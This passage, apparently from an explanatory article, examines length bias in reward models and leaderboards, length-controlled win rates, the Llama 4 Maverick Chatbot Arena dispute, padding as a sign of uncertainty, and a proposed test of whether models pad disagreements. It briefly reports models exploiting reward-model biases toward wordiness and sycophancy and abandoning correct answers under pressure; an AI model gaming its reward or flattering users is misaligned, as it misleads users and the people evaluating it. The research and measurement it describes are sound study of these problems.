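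Lamparth and colleagues also prove mathematically that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a remedy has removed a bias or replaced it with another. The new bias may appear only in the answers the trained model writes, which differ from those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a replacement.

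After training a model to give shorter corrections, a team should measure the length of its answers, how many false claims it corrects, how often the replacement fact is right, how confident it sounds when it is right and when it is wrong, and how often it gives up a right answer under pressure. The correction rate is especially important because just telling a model to be brief can weaken its corrections. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the training from at least two different starting models, because the same reward model can affect each one differently.

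### Comparing models without rewarding length

The tests that developers use to compare models can favor length as well. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. Both now offer versions that adjust for length, and the adjustment resembles the formula for length bias with the length term made explicit:

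> difference in scores = difference in model quality + bonus per word × difference in length

The evaluators use the comparisons to estimate the separate effects of quality and length, then calculate the win rate with the difference in length set to zero. If a model wins 60% of votes with answers that are 100 words longer, and the estimated length bonus is 0.4 log-odds points per 100 words, its adjusted win rate is about 50%. Chatbot Arena's version, called style control, also adjusts for formatting such as headings and lists.

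A dispute in April 2025 showed how much style can matter in such rankings. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, where it gave chatty, emoji-filled answers and reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when the site added it. The site's operators said that style and tone had been an important factor and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to voters. The two versions differed in more than length, so the episode doesn't show how many votes came from padding.

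Adjusting for length reduces the advantage of long answers but doesn't remove it. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which one model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. The adjustment can also unfairly penalize an answer that is longer for a good reason, because it treats 20 words about swollen ankles the same as 20 words of pleasantries.

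For corrections, a team can avoid much of this by judging content and length separately. Reviewers first check whether each answer contains every part a short disagreement needs, and the team then compares the word counts of the answers that pass.

### Padding as a sign of doubt

Some padding probably comes from uncertainty. Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that models may hedge, qualify and elaborate more when unsure, and who call this verbosity compensation. The wordy answers showed more uncertainty than concise ones and contained less of the correct information.

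An unusually long answer can be a sign that the assistant is unsure. If it answers most questions about medicines in 40 words but takes 200 for one combination, it may be less sure of that answer. Cutting the extra 160 words makes the answer quicker to read but no more reliable, and it hides the sign of uncertainty.

A better correction would replace the padding with a short statement of any doubt that affects the user's decision. In training, the team could reward such statements when the model's answer is wrong or its repeated attempts give different answers, and penalize them when the model is reliably right. Otherwise the model may learn to add the same disclaimer to every answer.

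### Do models pad disagreements more than agreements?

An assistant might pad a correction to soften it or to defend itself against an objection. Lamparth and colleagues compared the lengths of 14,375 replies by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than those that did not.

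The difference in length appeared in six of the eight models and is plausibly between 109 and 140 characters. But an AI judge decided which replies took the person's side, and length was not reliably linked to the one-word verdicts that the models gave separately. More importantly, a longer reply isn't necessarily padded. Telling people that they treated a friend badly may require more explanation than agreeing with them.

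Lamparth and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that training a model to exploit a reward model's bias toward either wordiness or sycophancy also increased the other. Such training would produce longer answers that agree with the user.

It is plausible that models pad disagreements more than agreements, but these findings, including the formula for length bias, do not establish it. A reward model that gives every answer the same bonus per word does not specifically favor longer disagreements. Disagreements could still grow more if their lengths vary more in the original model. With the earlier figures, a spread of 30 words leads to 36 added words, while a spread of 40 leads to 64. Uncertainty could lengthen disagreements further, because an assistant is right less often when it disagrees with the user.

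A team could test it with pairs of messages that differ only in whether the user is right:

1. Write each question twice, once with a true claim and once with a false one. The investor could say that a 25% rise makes up for a 20% fall, or that a 20% rise does.

2. Collect the assistant's answers, and keep the pairs in which it correctly agrees with the true claim and corrects the false one.

3. Ask editors to remove every word that the user doesn't need, while keeping the verdict, any corrected fact, the deciding reason, any doubt that affects the decision and any warning. The share of words they remove is the padding. For the 179-word ibuprofen reply, it is 77%.

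4. Compare the padding within each pair. If the differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points.

5. Score the original and edited answers with the reward model. If padding raises the score more for disagreements than for agreements, the reward model is part of the cause. If it raises both equally, the team should look at how much the original model's answers vary in length and how often it is unsure.

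Running the same test before and after preference training would show whether training created the difference or the model already had it.
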